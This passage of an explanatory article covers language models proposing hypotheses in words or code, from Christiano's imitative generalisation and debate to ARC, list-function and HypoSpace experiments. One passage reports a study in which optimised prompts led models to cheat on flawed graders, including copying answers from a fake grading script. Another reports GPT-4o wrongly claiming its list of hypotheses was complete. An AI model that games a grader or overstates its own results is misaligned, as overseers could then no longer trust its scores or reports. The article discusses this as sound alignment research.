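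One weakness of the formula is that it counts the prior only once, while the other term grows with every labelled photograph. Suppose people find the wolf-like description 100 times as plausible as the snow rule, but give the correct label a probability of 0.90 when using the description and 0.95 when using the snow rule. After 86 photographs, the snow rule scores higher. The prior can decide between texts that predict D about equally well, but over a large dataset only an extremely lopsided prior could outweigh a small difference in accuracy.

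A commenter asked Christiano whether the last network reintroduces the strange prior. He replied that it only has to imitate people on inputs of the same kind as its training sample, where neural networks do well. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that a network could still give a catastrophic answer so rarely that it never showed up in training. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees good answers only on average and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

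Christiano and Barnes both acknowledge that much is missing from their proposals. A computer can't easily search through texts, because neural network training relies on gradients (the direction in which a small change improves the score), and a text has no gradient. Both suggest having people write candidate texts and training a model to imitate them. A pretrained language model that proposes hypotheses is already close to such a model.

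Length is another difficulty, because a text that holds everything a large network could learn from D might fill a library. Christiano originally proposed having a second model produce any passage on request and using debate, in which two AI models argue over an answer and a human judges, so that people would read only the relevant passages. In a later comment, he said that he had mostly moved away from this view and now expected z to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network".

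Barnes considers a compromise in which z is a neural network with written notes, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A note can be wrong without making the predictions on D any worse, as when someone labels the snow detector as a husky detector. Barnes hopes that people would reject such a note once they saw that the supposed husky detector ignored ears, tail and coat.

People can also misjudge a long text. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) describes this problem, which Irving, Shah and Hubinger had raised in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). People can weigh only a few statements at a time, so someone has to combine many small judgments into one probability for the whole text. Multiplying them doesn't work, because a thousand independent statements that are each 99% certain have a joint probability of about 0.004%, and real statements aren't independent.

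Judging the statements in pairs doesn't solve the problem either, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. The statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 2 or 3" can't all be true, yet any two of them are both true with probability 1/4. If the last statement is "the roll is 1 or 4" instead, the probability for each pair is the same, but now all three are true together with probability 1/4. A dishonest debater could show a judge the pairs and pass off an impossible text as a plausible one. This is much less of a problem for one-sentence hypotheses like those in the Number Game, which a person can judge as a whole.

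*Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes an interview with Filan (2021) in which Barnes said of the proposal that they had nothing in mind "that actually seems like it would work", though it seemed like the right sort of direction.

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph et al., 2026) reports the closest experiment. One commenter noted its similarity to imitative generalisation and knew of no other empirical work on that idea. The experiment used three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring, so that a model could earn a high score by cheating. A language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a second model and kept the versions that scored best. Most of the resulting instructions that led to frequent cheating described the cheating in plain English.

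One exception was a sentence left in a set of instructions after the team had removed the explicit description. Describing the model as a logic engine "designed to interact with a grading script", it made the model copy answers from a fake grading script more often, although it contains no instruction to copy. A person who judged the sentence by its content could easily approve it. Christiano's scheme partly protects against this because it scores the text z by what people predict with it, which ties the text's effect to its human meaning. But this protection weakens once networks make the predictions in people's place.

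### Knowledge that people cannot state

In two of the three tasks, no written instructions scored as well as ordinary training, and Biddulph and colleagues suggest that some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made a similar point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His main example was that people can pick out a familiar face from a million others but usually can't say how. If an intended concept depends on this kind of knowledge, the person can't write it down, and the proposer might not be able to either.

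One reply is that a person only has to recognise the rule on a list, not write it. Polanyi discussed a similar method, in which police let witnesses build a face from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. He accepted that this communicates much of what the witness knows, but added that witnesses must match the pictures to their memory and can't say how they do it.

A description can also draw on the reader's tacit knowledge without explaining it. "A large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" works for people who can already recognise dogs and wolves, and Barnes notes that the task would be trickier for labellers who had never seen a dog. Similarly, the words "dogs" and "pets" are enough to distinguish two interpretations of what someone meant, even though nobody can define a dog well enough to program a detector.

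These replies don't help when the concept has no name and readers don't share the skill. An editor may reliably sense which opening paragraphs work, but calling them "good openings" doesn't tell anyone else how to recognise one. Barnes thinks that showing people a few examples of a breed is probably much easier than explaining how to recognise it, and suggests adding diagrams to the written instructions (z). People are at least good at vision, but it is much less clear how to help them follow written instructions about protein folding. For concepts of this kind, it may be better to keep the examples and let a network compare new cases with them directly, even though nobody can then read the rule.

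### Sentences with more than one reading

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding two. After 1,000 the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Telling him "add two" doesn't help, because he understands those words differently, and he could misunderstand any further explanation too. A sentence that states a rule, like a handful of examples, may therefore fit many rules.

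The experiments contain milder cases of ambiguity. "Powers of two" may or may not include 1. In Ellis's experiments, "shapes with the majority color" is unclear when two of four shapes are blue, one is green and one is yellow, because blue is the most common color but not a strict majority. "The largest blue shape" could mean the largest of the blue shapes, or the largest shape overall if it is blue.

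Ellis acknowledges that natural language is usually imprecise and says he deferred the problem by translating each sentence into Python. The translator wrote each program by choosing the most likely option at every step, so every sentence received exactly one reading. If the proposer writes "powers of two" and the translator leaves out 1, there may be no hypothesis on the list that includes 1. The weights on the hypotheses would then show no uncertainty about 1, even though the phrase is still ambiguous.

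A straightforward repair is to sample several programs for each sentence and treat each as a separate hypothesis. The filter can drop the readings that conflict with the examples, and the learner can query a case where the rest disagree, such as whether 1 belongs. This covers only the readings that the translator produces, so the problem of coverage recurs among programs, where the intended reading may be missing.

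Wittgenstein himself thought that following a rule doesn't ultimately rest on interpreting it. People share training and customs, and at some point they just go on in the same way. In practical terms, this reply means that a learner only has to agree with the person on the cases that come up, without proving that its reading is the only possible one. Christiano's scheme relies on this agreement, because people apply z using their ordinary understanding of it. That works as long as the labellers understand the words as the task's author did.

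### Intentions that nobody has settled yet

The discussion so far has assumed that the person has a definite concept in mind and that the difficulty is finding it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart questioned that assumption in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. Hart argued that whoever made the rule probably never thought about toy cars, so there is no earlier intention to discover. When the case comes up, someone has to weigh the children's pleasure against the quiet of the park, and the decision makes the rule's aim more definite.

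The whole framework of hypotheses and filters is awkward to apply when a person hasn't yet decided what they mean. If they haven't decided whether toy cars count, neither "vehicles including toy cars" nor "vehicles except toy cars" is the intended concept yet, even if both are on the list. Bayes' rule treats the person's answer as evidence about what they already meant. If they decide while answering, a different question, or the same questions in another order, might have led to a different rule.

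A list of hypotheses is still useful when the person's intention isn't fixed, arguably more so than when it is. It can bring up the toy car before a park keeper has to deal with one, and it lets the person compare whole rules as well as single cases. But the system should record the person's answer as a decision they may later revise, so a strict filter that permanently deletes every rule in conflict with an early answer is a poor fit.

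### Words and code

A program gives the same answer to the same input every time (unless it includes randomness), and anyone can run it on the examples. Piriyakulkij and colleagues argue that code suits things that are hard to express precisely in words, such as physical details, the shape of a hand-drawn character, or the exact rules of a board game, while language suits fuzzier, higher-level ideas. They recommend words for the prior and code for the likelihood. Ellis's results give some support for keeping the words, since his model matched people's judgments better with English hypotheses than with Python ones. He leaves open whether language models could write English precise enough to do without the code.

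A program is too precise when the person meant something vague. For "numbers around 20", it has to set exact limits, perhaps 15 to 25, which include 15 but exclude 14. Combining several programs can approximate the vagueness. If "15 to 25", "18 to 22" and "10 to 30" get equal weight, 20 belongs to the concept with certainty, 16 with a probability of two thirds, and 12 with a probability of one third.

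But the learner then treats vagueness as if it were ignorance about where the true line is. The expected information gain from asking whether 16 belongs is about 0.92 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no question, so the learner has a strong reason to ask. The person may have no view, though, and if they say yes just to move on, a strict filter permanently removes the hypothesis "18 to 22".

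A language model can instead judge the fit directly. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used one this way in their shopping task, because a Python program generally can't express whether a product agrees with a customer's answer. The model can also treat 16 as a borderline case, which is probably closer to what the person meant. But the result then depends on how the model interprets the words, and nobody can inspect that interpretation line by line as they could a program.

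## Experiments with a hidden rule

In a hidden-rule experiment, the experimenter chooses a rule, shows the learner a few inputs with their outputs, and scores the learner's proposed rule on held-out examples. This avoids the problem of vague or unsettled intentions, because the experimenter fixes the rule beforehand. Two kinds of task have been especially popular.

The first is the grid puzzle, as in ARC, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells, before and after a hidden rule is applied, and must produce the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives typical rules, such as moving objects as if gravity pulled them, or removing everything except the largest structure.

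In a list-function task, the inputs and outputs are lists of numbers. In one task, [97, 97, 97, 97] becomes [97, 97, 97], [4, 4, 4] becomes [4, 4], [76, 42, 17, 76, 17] becomes [76, 17], and a list without repeats becomes an empty list. The rule "Delete the first occurrence of each number" fits all four pairs. The standard collection has 250 tasks, and experimenters usually show eight pairs and hold back eight more.

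### Hypothesis Search

Wang and colleagues drew their 100 puzzles at random from ARC's training set. They gave GPT-4 each grid as an array of numbers, with a key to the colours and two worked examples that a person had described in words. Testing each of its 64 hypotheses could cost up to $1.50, or up to $96 per puzzle. They had GPT-4 condense the list to 8, and also tried having a person pick a correct hypothesis from the full list, if there was one.

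For each remaining hypothesis, GPT-4 wrote eight Python programs. If none reproduced every example, GPT-4 revised them in up to three rounds of feedback. The feedback was either a program's error message or an example the program had got wrong, with the correct output.

The table gives the number of puzzles solved out of 100. For the first two versions, Wang and colleagues describe no rounds of feedback.

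| Version | Without feedback | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 gives the output grid directly | 17 | – |
| GPT-4 writes 64 programs, with no hypotheses in words | 23 | – |
| GPT-4 condenses its 64 hypotheses into 8 | 24 | 30 |
| A person picks one of the 64 hypotheses | 26 | 33 |
| A person writes the hypothesis | 38 | 45 |

Human selection added only three puzzles to the fully automatic version, a difference that could easily be chance. Human-written hypotheses added another twelve. (In the paper's text, the 33% with human selection is "on par" with the human-written version, but the table gives 45% for the latter.) So GPT-4 missed a fair number of puzzles because it didn't propose the right rule. Even with a human description for every puzzle, 55 remained unsolved. Some of those descriptions were probably ambiguous, and some rules are hard to program. In one puzzle, for example,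 the solver has to find an irregular shape and fill it with an irregular pattern.

The table gives less clear evidence that writing the rule in words before writing code helps. The condensed hypotheses solved 30 puzzles with feedback but 24 without it, only one more than the programs alone, so most of the advantage on ARC may come from the feedback. Two other datasets give somewhat stronger evidence. On 100 list functions, 64 hypotheses with one program each solved 69%, compared with 59% for 64 programs written straight from the examples and 31% for direct answers. On a simplified ARC with one-dimensional rows of cells, the corresponding figures were 73%, 61% and 40%. On a set of text-editing tasks, programs written with and without hypotheses both reached 94%.

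Running code was clearly important, because GPT-4 often couldn't carry out even a correct rule stated in words. When it had to apply a description itself, without a program, it solved 19% of the ARC puzzles, whether GPT-4 or a person had written the description.

A working program also does not prove that the hypothesis behind it stated the rule, because the model that wrote the program saw the examples too and could fill in whatever the hypothesis left out. One condensed hypothesis was to expand or duplicate the coloured shapes "according to the specified pattern". It specified no pattern but still led to a correct program. Of the 30 puzzles that the automatic version solved, 2 had no correct hypothesis among the original 64.

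For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran a 2020 program that used no language model and instead searched a hand-designed language of grid transformations. It solved 43 of the same 100 puzzles, more than any version in which GPT-4 wrote the hypotheses. The main argument for using language models to propose hypotheses at that point was generality, since the same method also handled lists and text.

### Refining a rule and applying it

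Qiu and colleagues tested the sentences more strictly. Their interpreter, the component that applies a rule to an input, was not given the examples, so the rule had to contain all the information needed to apply it. GPT-4 proposed up to five hypotheses per round, and a program scored each one by the share of examples it got right. GPT-4 then received the best hypothesis and the examples that hypothesis got wrong, and the process ran for up to three rounds.

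They used four datasets:

- ACRE, where the learner works out which objects set off a machine and may mark an object as undetermined.
- MiniSCAN, where 14 examples show how to translate made-up words into sequences of colour names.
- List functions.
- MiniARC, a version of ARC on 5 by 5 grids.

A task counted as solved only if the output was correct for every held-out example. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4 solved by this standard.

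| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 28.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| One hypothesis, no revision | 45.0 | 46.0 | 42.4 | 3.8 |
| Five hypotheses per round, up to three rounds | 59.0 | 85.0 | 61.2 | 14.6 |
| The same refined rules, applied by GPT-4 itself | 47.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 5.4 |

On list functions, proposing five hypotheses without revision raised the score from 42.4% to 52.4%, and revising a single hypothesis raised it to 52.8%, so the two methods seem to have helped about equally. Doing both raised the score to 61.2%.

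On MiniARC, the gain from 13.8% to 14.6% is one task out of 130. On individual grids, the written rules were much less accurate than direct answers (18.7% against 33.1%). Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of these puzzles depend on matching visual patterns, which a model trained on text has trouble recognizing in a grid of numbers. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images scored even lower.

Part of the trouble may be how GPT-4 revised its rules. It tended to add an exception for the example that had failed and keep the rest of the rule. In one case it changed "Remove the value 2 from the input list" to removing 6 if the list contained a 6, and otherwise 2. If the first idea is badly wrong, exceptions like this can raise the score on the examples without getting closer to the hidden rule. The same problem may have affected MiniSCAN, where revising one hypothesis at a time solved 95% of the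 tasks but choosing among five per round solved 85%. Qiu and colleagues suspect that having more hypotheses to choose from made it easier to select a rule that happened to fit the examples.

The last row of the table shows the gap between stating a rule and applying it. GPT-4 wrote rules that solved 85% of MiniSCAN tasks when a parser applied them, but none when GPT-4 applied them itself. The fall to zero exaggerates the gap, because each task has ten held-out examples and one error fails the whole task. Accuracy on individual examples fell from 93.3% to 67.6%, which is still a large drop. Neither asking GPT-4 to reason step by step nor taking a vote over several of its answers closed the gap.

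If a model can state a rule without being able to follow it, the stated rule is poor evidence of what the model will do when it answers directly. The rule is good evidence of what the whole system will do only if something reliable, such as a Python interpreter, applies it.

Small changes to the examples also greatly reduced accuracy. In the list functions, Qiu and colleagues replaced one or two numbers in some of the eight example outputs. When GPT-4 proposed a single hypothesis and did not revise it, it solved 42.4% of tasks with correct examples, 38.8% with one wrong example, 23.6% with two, and 12.4% with four. The older GPT-3.5, with the full refinement loop, fell from 35.6% to 15.6% with one wrong example. The loop may add to the loss because it repeatedly prompts the model to account for an output that no sensible rule would produce. Warning GPT-4 that some examples might be wrong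 recovered only part of the loss.

A follow-up experiment kept the MiniSCAN grammar but replaced the colour names in the outputs with made-up words. GPT-4's score with one hypothesis fell from 46% to 38%, so the familiar words must have been helping.

### Which puzzles yield to a stated rule

Neither set of experiments showed whether the puzzles that written rules failed to solve were hard or just poorly suited to the method. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared induction and transduction directly. They use "induction" to mean finding a program that explains the examples and then running it, and "transduction" to mean predicting the output grid without stating a program.

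Li and colleagues started with 100 human-written Python programs, each of which solved one ARC puzzle and could generate new grids for it. Language models mixed and altered these programs to produce about 100,000 new puzzles. The researchers then trained copies of the same small open model (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) on these puzzles, some to write the program and others to predict the grid. Because the model and the training puzzles were the same, any difference in what the copies could solve had to come from the approach or from chance.

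The two approaches solved similar numbers of puzzles, but mostly different ones. The split stayed much the same when Li and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Programs did better at exact calculation and at combining several concepts, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgments. On ConceptARC, a set of puzzles built around single concepts, programs were better at counting, and direct prediction was better at telling whether a shape was more horizontal or more vertical. This roughly fits Polanyi's argument, since people also find it easier to state a counting rule than to say what makes a shape look tall.

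A system can test a program on the examples and discard it if it fails, but it may find no program that passes. Direct prediction always gives an answer, but the system can't check that answer this way. Li and colleagues therefore tried programs first and used prediction when none fitted. After they scaled up the training data, the program writer solved 38% of ARC's 400 public validation puzzles, the predictor 43%, and the combination 56.75%. An average person solves about 60%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report of a yearly competition on the benchmark, reports that the best systems of either kind reached about 40% alone and that every top score combined the two.

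The 38% score required 20,000 sampled programs per puzzle. With a few hundred, the score fell to 14%. The formula for rare hypotheses predicts a drop like this. A program that the model writes once in 10,000 tries has an 86% chance of appearing in 20,000 samples, but only a 3% or 4% chance in a few hundred.

A bigger search also finds more unintended rules that fit the training examples. About 9% of the programs that reproduced all the training examples got the test grid wrong, whereas Wang and colleagues had seen this on one puzzle. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first counts programs and the second counts puzzles. In about half of the affected puzzles, most of the programs that fit the training examples still gave the right answer, so a majority vote would have picked it. In the other half, programs with unintended rules were at least as common as those with the right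 one.

### From Python back to English

By 2025 the models were much stronger, but a single attempt at a program still rarely worked. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 solved 20.75% of the original ARC test puzzles in one try and GPT-4.1 solved 8%. Their system, SOAR, alternates between generating and revising programs and training the model on the results. With search, a 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4.1. They also report that search results tend to improve only with the logarithm of the computing budget, and that the underlying model ultimately limits them.

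Jeremy Berman's two systems allow a more direct comparison of English and code. His 2024 system evolved Python programs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping the best and asking for improved versions. ARC Prize, which runs the competition, measured its score on the original benchmark at 53.6%, compared with 14% for the model alone. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles released in 2025, he replaced the Python with English. Berman explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* that the rules were often too complex to express elegantly in code, and the programs became unwieldy and brittle.

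The English version works as follows:

1. Grok 4, a model from xAI, writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle.
2. Other copies of Grok 4 apply each set to the training inputs. The score depends on how many outputs they get right, with partial credit for correct cells.
3. If no set is perfect, the model revises each of the best five, using a display of the cells that came out wrong.
4. If that fails too, the model sees the best five together and writes five new sets that combine their strengths.

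This method solved 29.4% of ARC-AGI-2, up from the previous record of 25%. It relies on a language model to apply the rules, an ability GPT-4 lacked in 2023. Qiu and colleagues' finding is therefore best read as describing the models of that time, though nobody has shown that the gap is gone. Berman also reports that models would confidently call an object symmetrical when it plainly wasn't, and couldn't see the error when corrected. A model that makes such mistakes may misapply a good rule, and the filter would then drop the rule.

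It is unclear whether English works better than code for expressing the rules. Eric Pang's system, which evolved Python programs and built up a library of reusable parts, reached 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). That is close to Berman's score, and the systems differed in more than the language of their rules. Imbue (2026), an AI company, combined English and code in a system that evolves Python programs for ARC-AGI-2 but requires the model to describe the rule in words before it writes any code. In *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a language model writes only the starting programs, in a small fixed language, and a genetic algorithm then mutates and recombines them without further use of the model.

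### High scores without a stated rule

ARC-AGI-2 is now close to solved. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed 54% as the best verified result, from a refinement system that Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The full system cost about $31 a puzzle, while the model by itself scored 31% at $0.81 a puzzle. By July 2026, general-purpose models were scoring much higher. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 90.4% for Claude Opus 5, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *GPT-5.6 Series* reports 92.5% for OpenAI's model.

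The benchmark requires only a grid, and some solvers never write a rule that a person could read. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly improves its answer, scored 45% on the original ARC and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant reports about 76% and 17% for a network of 75 million parameters that predicts grids directly. Its researchers had first tried to train a scoring function to guide an evolutionary search, but this worked less well than they had hoped.

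The leading models write out reasoning before they answer. ARC Prize suggests that this chain of thought can be seen as a program in natural language, and parts of it look a lot like proposing and filtering hypotheses. In one excerpt, Claude Opus 4.5 writes that its solution fails a requirement and that it will try other arrangements. But a chain of thought may mention several rules and then drop them, and no outside program runs the final one on the examples. The length of the reasoning also varies enormously. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens, perhaps 70 words, while a version of Gemini 3 built for longer reasoning used 138,000. These models' score of 92.5% counts correct grids, so it can't be used to tell how often they could have stated the right rule.

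The puzzles may also have become more familiar to models. While testing Gemini 3, ARC Prize gave the model grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colours for the numbers. ARC Prize concludes that ARC data is well represented in what the model learned, and believes this is helping models on both versions of the benchmark, though it can't say how much. The scoring puzzles are private, so models haven't necessarily memorised the answers. But they could have learned which sorts of rule ARC's designers like, which would be a very good prior for this benchmark and perhaps a poor one elsewhere.

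ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, gives more direct signs that models form explicit rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. The Decoder reports that on a separate private benchmark of puzzle games, Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game before making its first move. Stating the rules before seeing any evidence for them suggests that they came from the model's prior knowledge. That game used common mechanics, and Opus 5 scored below its predecessor on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

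### Logic programs and borrowed meaning

The effect of familiar names is easier to isolate in inductive logic programming, a branch of program induction that infers logical rules from examples and background facts. In *ALBI*, Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026) had language models propose rules in the logic language Prolog. A Prolog system tests three candidates per round and reports whether the best one is too general (it covers examples it should exclude) or too specific (it misses examples it should cover). If a rule is correct for the examples it covers, the system keeps it and prompts the model for more rules to cover the rest.

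All three language models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) solved all 30 tasks, in 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average. Popper, a conventional program that searches the space of rules systematically, also solved all 30. It needed 6.8 rounds, but its rounds were much shorter, so it took 82 seconds per task, compared with 334 to 1,632 seconds for the language models. Popper is also guaranteed to search its whole hypothesis space, unlike a language model.

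Benterki and colleagues then replaced every meaningful name, such as "parent", with an arbitrary label. The models still solved every task, but they needed more rounds, averaging between 1.9 and 2.6. In one task based on Zendo, the proposed rules also became clumsier, going from two clauses to seven. So on tasks like these, the models can find rules from structure alone, and meaningful names act as a prior that helps them do it faster. Misleading names would presumably slow them down, though the experiment didn't test that.

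In the Zendo task, the models also went beyond the vocabulary they had been given by using Prolog's built-in inequality test, which Popper didn't have. This made the hypothesis space larger than the designer had specified, which helped in this task.

### Agreement on the held-out examples

In the ALBI experiments, a task counts as solved if the rules fit all the examples provided, with none held back. One task, working out which pointers in a program can refer to which objects, had no negative examples. Gemini wrote the correct textbook rules. Popper's solution relied on coincidences in the background facts and, according to Benterki and colleagues, would fail on larger programs. GPT-5.4 Pro found a correct rule but made it incorrect when asked in a later step to shorten it, and the incorrect rule still passed. All three solutions count towards the 100%.

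Held-out examples would catch some of these errors, depending on how often the wrong rule and the intended one give different answers. If they disagree on a fraction d of the inputs that the experimenter might draw, the wrong rule passes n independent held-out examples with probability (1 − d)^n. A rule that is wrong on a tenth of inputs passes eight examples 43% of the time. In the Number Game, "powers of two" and "powers of two except 32" disagree on one number in a hundred, so eight random test numbers would fail to separate them 92% of the time.

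The list function from the beginning of the section has a rival of this kind. "Delete the last occurrence of each number" fits the same four pairs as "delete the first occurrence". The two rules always leave the same numbers, but not always in the same order. For example, [1, 2, 2, 1] becomes [2, 1] if the first occurrences are deleted and [1, 2] if the last ones are. This difference could easily go undetected in a test on held-out lists with few repeats.

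More held-out examples help only if they include inputs on which the rules differ. If the experimenter draws them the same way as the training examples, they may share the same accidental regularities, as more photographs of huskies on snow would. Qiu and colleagues made the test harder by keeping the examples fixed and testing on longer lists and larger grids. Scores fell, but generally less for written rules than for direct answers, which is some evidence that the written rules captured more than the surface of the examples. Success on a task can mislead even when people can read the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures, one of which is completing a level of a game without learning how the game works.

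The low rate of correct-unintended rules in these experiments is also partly due to the tasks. Their designers wanted puzzles with one right answer and chose examples that would lead to it. Qiu and colleagues checked the list functions by hand and found that eight examples were generally enough to convey the pattern. Someone who gives a system three examples of what they want usually hasn't checked whether those examples are enough.

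## Experiments that count every rule consistent with the examples

Held-out examples can show whether a system found one particular rule, but not how many other rules fit the original examples or whether the proposer would have written them. Measuring what a proposer leaves out requires a complete list of the consistent hypotheses, which is possible only when the hypothesis space is small enough for a computer to enumerate.

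Chen and colleagues built HypoSpace around three tasks of this kind. They released it in 2025, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

### Three tasks with complete lists

In the causal task, the hidden rule is a network of arrows without loops. The model learns which nodes change when someone perturbs a given node, and proposes networks that would produce those effects. If perturbing A changes both B and C in a three-node network, five networks fit. If perturbing B also changes C, the only two left are A → B → C and the same chain with a direct arrow from A to C. Perturbing single nodes cannot distinguish these two, because each perturbation changes the same nodes in both.

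In the 3D task, the model sees a small grid from above and proposes structures of blocks that could stand on it. The view shows which cells hold blocks but not how high the stacks are. No block may float. With stacks of up to three blocks, one occupied cell allows 3 structures and three occupied cells allow 27.

The Boolean task is loosely based on genetics. The model is shown whether a mother, a father and their offspring have some trait, and proposes logical expressions that would predict the offspring's trait from the parents'.

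A program checks every proposal exactly, so no person or language model has to judge it. The program then computes three measures. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations, uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal, and coverage is the share of all consistent hypotheses that the model proposed. Chen and colleagues usually asked for as many proposals as there were consistent hypotheses, so a model could reach 100% coverage only if it never made a mistake or repeated itself.

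### A small Boolean case by hand

Let M mean that the mother has the trait and F that the father has it. Suppose the only operators are AND and OR, with at most two per expression. HypoSpace's checker treats "F OR M" as a repeat of "M OR F" and reduces "M AND M" to "M". By those conventions there are eight expressions:

- M
- F
- M AND F
- M OR F
- M AND (M OR F)
- F AND (M OR F)
- M OR (M AND F)
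- F OR (M AND F)

Now suppose the mother has the trait, the father doesn't, and the offspring does. Four expressions fit: "M", "M OR F", "M AND (M OR F)" and "M OR (M AND F)". If a model proposes "M", "M OR F", "F OR M" and "M AND F", its validity is 75%, because the last one doesn't fit. Its uniqueness is also 75%, because the third repeats the second. Its coverage is 50%, because it proposed two of the four expressions that fit.

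But "M AND (M OR F)" is true exactly when M is true, and so is "M OR (M AND F)". The four consistent expressions therefore make only two different sets of predictions, which disagree only when the father alone has the trait. The model's list already covers both sets. The checker keeps the longer expressions separate because they could stand for different biological mechanisms. That makes sense for a scientist who wants to know how inheritance works, but someone who only wants correct predictions doesn't need the longer ones.

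On a larger scale, HypoSpace's Boolean task also counts different ways of writing the same rule as separate hypotheses. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so 16 sets of predictions are possible, and one observation leaves 8 of them. But Chen and colleagues count 40 consistent expressions in an instance with one observation. Low coverage in this task therefore partly reflects models' failure to write the same rule in longer ways.

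### How much the models covered

The table gives average coverage, in percent, at the hardest of the three standard levels of each task.

| Model | Causal, six nodes | 3D, 27 structures | Boolean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 95.1 | 47.4 |
| Grok-4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
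| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 | 6.0 | 11.0 |

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 found every consistent causal graph when the graphs had four or five nodes, so a strong model can list a small number of possibilities almost without error. When 160 graphs were consistent, every graph the models proposed was still valid, but GPT-5 found only 71.2% of the 160, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.4% and Grok-4 57.7%.

This is the clearest case of high validity with low coverage. In the hardest Boolean setting, validity fell too, to 65.1% for GPT-5 and 68.1% for GPT-4o. A test of correctness alone would therefore have ranked GPT-4o first, although it covered less than a third as much as GPT-5. GPT-4o mostly repeated itself, which keeps validity up when the repeated answer is valid.

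GPT-5 and the other models that reason at length before answering generally had higher coverage but cost more. Nine runs cost $93 with GPT-5 and $11 with GPT-4o. The paper groups Claude Opus 4 with the reasoning models, but it used only about 390,000 tokens per run, compared with 320,000 for GPT-4o and 1.3 million for GPT-5. It may have done little extended reasoning in these tests, which would help explain its middling coverage.

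### Whether the models saw their earlier answers

Chen and colleagues write that they drew independent samples from a fixed prompt, but their formulas for each task include the history of earlier proposals in the model's input.

GPT-5 almost certainly had access to its earlier answers, because its coverage was too high for independent draws. If M hypotheses fit the examples and a model makes M independent draws, its expected coverage is highest when it draws each hypothesis with equal probability. That maximum is 1 − (1 − 1/M)^M, which is 63.9% for 27 hypotheses and 63.3% for 160. GPT-5 covered 98.8% of the 27 structures and 71.2% of the 160 graphs.

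The repeats look worse because the models had a record of what they had already proposed. The coverage figures are also too optimistic for systems that sample each hypothesis separately. With one draw per consistent hypothesis, such a system would average at most about 64% coverage on these tasks, and the sampling bound is far lower if the proposer strongly favours a few hypotheses.

### The preference for simple rules

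Some kinds of hypotheses were missing more often than others. Chen and colleagues split each list into simple and complex hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as simple if it had at most three arrows in the causal task, at most three operators in the Boolean task, or at least half its blocks on the ground in the 3D task.

By that last definition, 17 of the 27 structures with three occupied cells (63%) are simple. Of GPT-4o's valid proposals, which were mostly low stacks, 92% were simple. On six-node causal graphs, 93% of GPT-4o's valid proposals were simple, compared with 47% for the models that found nearly all the graphs. Claude Opus 4 covered 71% of the simple graphs and 36% of the complex ones. The strongest models showed hardly any preference for simple hypotheses in these two tasks, but they covered nearly the whole list, so any preference they had could not have shown up in their proposals.

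In the hardest Boolean setting, all seven models covered 0% of the complex expressions. Up to 4% of their valid proposals had four or five operators, but the checker may have reduced these to shorter forms. GPT-5 covered 68% of the simple expressions and 48% overall, so roughly 30% of the expressions on the list must have been complex. A little over half of the expressions GPT-5 missed were therefore complex. The preference for simplicity explains a much smaller share of what GPT-4o missed, since it covered only 21% of the simple expressions.

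In the instance with 40 consistent expressions, three models also had to explain their reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23, Grok-4 found 22 and GPT-4o found 9. They worked up from the shortest expressions and stopped before reaching most of the longer ones. Keyword matching, a rough method, classified Gemini and Grok-4 as judging that they had listed enough, and GPT-4o as claiming that its list was complete. Since GPT-4o had found only 9 expressions, a model's claim that its list is complete looks like poor evidence that it is.

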